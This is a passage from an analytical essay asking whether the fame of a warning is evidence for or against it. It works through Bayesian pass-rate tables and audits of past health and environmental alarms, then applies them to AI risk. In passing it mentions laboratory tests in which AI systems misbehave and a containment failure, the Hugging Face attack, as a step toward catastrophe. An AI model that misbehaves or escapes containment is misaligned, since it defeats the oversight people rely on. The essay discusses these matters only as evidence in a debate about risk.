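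Doctors use the same formula to interpret diagnostic tests. *Regulatorisch Falsch Positive* (Greiner, 2023) applies the diagnostic-test analogy to regulators' mistakes. Suppose that 30 per cent of claims about new dangers are true, so 1,000 claims include 300 true ones and 700 false ones. The pass rates below are invented to show how the formula works.

| True claims that pass | False claims that pass | Probability that a passing claim is true |
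|---|---|---|
| 60% (180 claims) | 40% (280 claims) | 39% |
| 50% (150 claims) | 50% (350 claims) | 30% |
| 40% (120 claims) | 60% (420 claims) | 22% |

In the first row, most of the claims that pass are false, but passing still raises the probability that a claim is true from 30 to 39 per cent. So even if a skeptic is right that most famous alarms were mistaken, it may be wrong to count fame against a claim. When true and false alarms pass at the same rate, passing doesn't change the probability. The skeptic's inference holds only when false alarms pass more often than true ones, as in the third row.

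Even then the probability falls only to 22 per cent, far too small a drop to show that a claim is a hoax. False claims would have to meet the conditions about eight times as often as true ones to bring it down from 30 to 5 per cent.

In the third row, 180 of the claims that fail are true and 280 are false, so a failing claim has a 39 per cent chance of being true. Anyone who treats publicity as evidence against a danger must also, oddly, treat obscurity as evidence for it.

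There are reasons to think that false alarms pass easily. MIT Technology Review's *The Cell Phone Scare* imagines a laboratory that tests whether cell phones cause cancer and finds nothing, after which a second laboratory tries. If the phones are harmless and each study has a 5 per cent chance of a false positive, the chance that at least one of 20 studies finds an effect is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

This explains how a false claim gets its first evidence, but it doesn't produce the result in the third row, because twenty competent studies of a real effect would be even more likely to find something.

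A better argument for the third row is that people who invent a danger can choose the most dramatic one available, which people who discover a danger can't do. Campaigners against sewage, for example, couldn't replace it with a more dramatic problem. This is plausible, but we would need to check the record of past warnings to see whether it happens often enough to reverse the pass rates.

### Mazur's 31 warnings

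The sociologist Allan Mazur, who had traced the wave of environmental coverage in the late 1980s, later studied whether people could have told true warnings from false ones at the start. His book *True Warnings and False Alarms* (2004) examines 31 health warnings from 1948 to 1971, including warnings about fluoridation, nuclear weapons tests and birth control pills. He took them from a 1977 book by Edward Lawless on public controversies over technology. The cases were old enough that scientists had largely settled them.

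Mazur judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 mistaken, according to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of the book. That is 58 per cent valid, but with so few cases the margin of error runs from about 41 to 74 per cent, even if the warnings are treated as a random sample.

The figure does not show whether true warnings were more likely than false ones to become controversies, because Lawless's list includes only warnings that did. If 30 per cent of all health warnings in the period were true, true warnings were about three times as likely as false ones to reach the list. If 58 per cent were true, both were equally likely to reach it, and if the share was higher still, false warnings were more likely to. The actual share is unknown because nobody has counted the warnings that went unnoticed.

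Comparing warnings within the list is more useful. Mazur identified warnings that sources or journalists had made unusual efforts to publicize, and found them no more or less likely to be valid than warnings that received routine coverage. The amount of coverage also seemed unrelated to whether a warning was valid. This matches the second row of the table, in which publicity does not change the probability. With only 31 cases, however, the comparison could easily miss a moderate difference in either direction, and even the least publicized warnings had received some attention.

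Mazur found that reports of ordinary research at recognized scientific institutions proved true more than twice as often as warnings from government officials or citizen advocates. Warnings were also more likely to be true if they appeared when other health threats were not already in the news. His results support treating scientific validation differently from the other conditions.

These signs are not always reliable. Rachel Carson, whose *Silent Spring* (1962) warned about the pesticide DDT, was a writer with some scientific training who did not work at a research institution. Her readers remembered two recent alarms, a false one over cranberries and a true one over the drug thalidomide. By both of Mazur's signs, readers should have doubted her warning, but DDT was harming wildlife.

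### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Critics of precautionary regulation often say that it leads governments to restrict harmless things. *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner's chapter in a European Environment Agency report, examines that complaint by checking the critics' own examples. The chapter builds on *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, an earlier article by Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007).

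They searched for phrases such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", interviewed experts, and collected 88 cases that someone had called a false alarm. Most of the cases came from a few books, including Mazur's book and *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times*, a catalogue by the American Council on Science and Health, an advocacy group.

Hansen and Tickner counted a case as a false positive only if regulators had acted on the suspected risk and later evidence gave at least 67 per cent confidence that the risk was absent. To judge the evidence, they looked first at reviews by international panels, then at national reviews, and finally at journal articles. Their list of cases gives these totals.

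| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Ozone depletion |
| The evidence remained unsettled | 32 | Bovine growth hormone |
| Regulators never acted | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics had considered only some of the risks | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in meat |
| False positive | 4 | Saccharin |

The list included ozone depletion because a book had disputed it as late as 1994. It also included acid rain and global warming, and Hansen and Tickner classed all three as real. Critics of environmental alarms have evidently dismissed some real dangers as false alarms.

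The total of four, though, counts only false claims that regulators acted on, so it leaves out some that won public attention. The false claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism received heavy coverage and persuaded many parents to refuse the vaccine, but it is missing from the four only because no regulator acted on it. If every unsettled or unregulated case were false, the total would be 47 of 88, or 53 per cent, instead of about 5 per cent. Neither percentage is a rate for warnings in general, because Hansen and Tickner started from cases that critics had already called false.

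Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, argued that the earlier article called highly uncertain risks "real" on questionable grounds, such as treating regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values or ambiguous statistical associations as proven causes. Criteria like these could classify a nonexistent risk as real, which might explain why the audit found so few false positives. The flavoring monosodium glutamate looks like an example, since Hansen and Tickner list it as a real risk while the US Food and Drug Administration considers it generally safe. Hansen and Tickner concede that other researchers might sort the cases differently, but they expect the number of genuine false positives to stay small.

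In one of the four, a claim had strong scientific authority behind it but was never validated. In January 1976 a new strain of swine flu infected soldiers at Fort Dix, a US Army base in New Jersey, and one of them died. The virus resembled the one that had killed tens of millions of people in 1918 and 1919, and three popular theories about the timing of epidemics suggested that another was due. President Gerald Ford's scientific advisers voted unanimously to vaccinate the whole country. The expected epidemic never came, and officials suspended the program over a possible link with a rare nerve disease after about 40 million Americans had received the vaccine.

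Eminent scientists backed the claim, a president publicized it and Congress provided 135 million dollars. The direct evidence was much weaker. When British researchers gave the virus to six volunteers, four developed minor symptoms and the other two had none. Still, precautions can be justified even if the claim behind them turns out to be false. Hansen and Tickner doubt that the decision was an overreaction, given what scientists knew and how many people might have died.

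The case against saccharin failed for a different reason. The sweetener did cause bladder cancer in rats, but by a mechanism that appears to be irrelevant in humans, so the mistake was in applying the results of sound experiments to people. Similarly, tests in which AI systems misbehave don't by themselves establish that AI would cause a catastrophe outside the laboratory.

The council's catalogue also supports the skeptical inference less than one might expect. According to the catalogue, whether the public demanded a ban or forgot about a scare generally depended on the product's role in daily life, not on the size of the risk. If so, public alarm is a poor guide to danger, but this does not show that false claims succeed more often than true ones.

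### An audit that found no true alarms

One study would support the skeptics if it were right. In *The Global Warming Alarm* (2011), an unpublished manuscript, the forecasting researcher Kesten Green looked for past alarms similar to the one over global warming. He gathered 71 suggestions from experts and the literature and kept 26. Each involved a forecast of human catastrophe caused by people's effects on the environment, was endorsed by experts, politicians and the media, and came with calls for strong action. These criteria overlap with several of Hannigan's conditions. Green judged that none of the 26 forecasts was accurate, and that governments had acted in 23 cases and done harm in 20.

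In *Forecasting global climate change*, Green and Armstrong (2014) used the result to argue that alarm over global warming was another example of a common social phenomenon. But ozone depletion meets all three of Green's criteria. An audit that finds no accurate alarms must have either omitted ozone depletion or counted it as a false alarm, and either would be a serious error.

The statistician Andrew Gelman had worked on radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses and causes lung cancer. In a blog post, *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles*, Gelman (2013) checked how Green and Armstrong had coded the two cases he knew. They had coded the radon forecast as wrong in direction, which would mean that radon in the home saves lives. Hansen and Tickner class radon as a real risk. Green and Armstrong had given the same code to the forecast about power lines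 and cancer, where Gelman thought the consensus was that there was no effect.

The approach has also done badly on the question it was meant to answer. Green and Armstrong concluded that a forecast of no change in global temperature would be more accurate than forecasts of warming over every period from one year to centuries. Ten years later, the world had its first full year more than 1.5°C above pre-industrial levels.

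Of the three audits, only Green's would put false alarms ahead of true ones, and its coding is the least trustworthy. Mazur's finding on hype is the most relevant to the question. Until there is a better study, someone who gave AI risk a 30 per cent chance of being real should not change that estimate after hearing about its films, donors and bestselling authors.

### Weaknesses in the list itself

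The pass rates mean little if analysts can't agree on what counts as passing. Hannigan drew his conditions largely from known successes, so they fit his examples. His first edition contained only three case studies of his own. Six conditions with three possible marks each give 729 (3⁶) possible profiles, far more than the number of claims anyone has examined. The cases examined so far are too few to show which conditions matter, or whether some matter only in combination.

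The result also depends on how strictly the conditions are applied. If a claim must fully meet all six, AI risk fails, but so did ozone depletion in 1987, when scientists had not yet agreed on what caused the hole. If partly meeting them is enough, AI risk passes, but so does light pollution, which stalled as a public issue. Moving the threshold changes the pass rates for both true and false claims, so an analyst could choose a threshold that gives the answer they prefer.

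Counterexamples make this worse. The early American rules on spray cans fit the list only if a testable mechanism can replace proof and a familiar symbol can replace a picture of the damage. Each change is reasonable, but a list that is loosened whenever a case contradicts it is hard to refute, and eventually almost any well-known claim would pass. Researchers could guard against this by setting the thresholds in advance and having the cases scored by people who do not know how they ended.

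### Does AI risk belong in this class?

The audits depended on hindsight. Mazur could sort his warnings because scientists kept studying the hazards for decades. Nobody could do this for a warning of human extinction that came true, because no one would be left to record it. Any list of past extinction warnings can therefore contain only false alarms and undecided cases, however high the risk was. Every earlier prediction of the end of humanity has failed, but this would be true in any world that still had people to point it out. Warnings of smaller disasters do not have this problem, because survivors can record which ones came true.

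Gelman raised a related doubt about comparing global warming with radon and power lines, whose possible harm has clear limits. He thought the comparison trivialized global warming, but he was open to learning about rare catastrophes from smaller events if researchers made the extrapolation an explicit part of their model. For AI, researchers would need to state how a failure of containment, such as the attack on Hugging Face, changes the probability of each later step.

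AI risk is also mostly a forecast, as ozone depletion was in 1974 and nuclear winter still is. But Molina and Rowland were forecasting the effects of a chemical already in the air, while most warnings about AI concern systems that nobody has built. Whether these warnings come true depends partly on what developers decide to build, which the warnings may influence. If governments restrict the most capable systems and no catastrophe follows, one side will say the rules worked and the other will say the danger was imaginary. Atmospheric scientists could settle that kind of argument about CFCs by measuring chlorine in the stratosphere.

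AI is also unusual in that its makers join in the warnings. Hansen and Tickner describe industries that recruited scientists to cast doubt on evidence against their products. A claim that survives such opposition has withstood critics with the money and motive to find its mistakes. The leading AI developers have put up less opposition to claims about AI's dangers. If the warnings also serve those companies' interests, as some critics argue, a false alarm about AI could get industry support that a false alarm about CFCs would not have had.

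Developers' support would also help a true warning, because they know their own systems better than outsiders do. Suppose that 60 per cent of true claims and 40 per cent of false ones would succeed against a hostile industry, while 80 per cent of both would succeed with a cooperative one. Success would then raise the probability that a claim is true from 30 to 39 per cent in the first case and leave it at 30 in the second. Meta and many investors still resist the warnings about AI, but the publicity that AI risk has received is probably weaker evidence, for or against the danger, than the same publicity would be for a hazard whose makers had fought the claim throughout.
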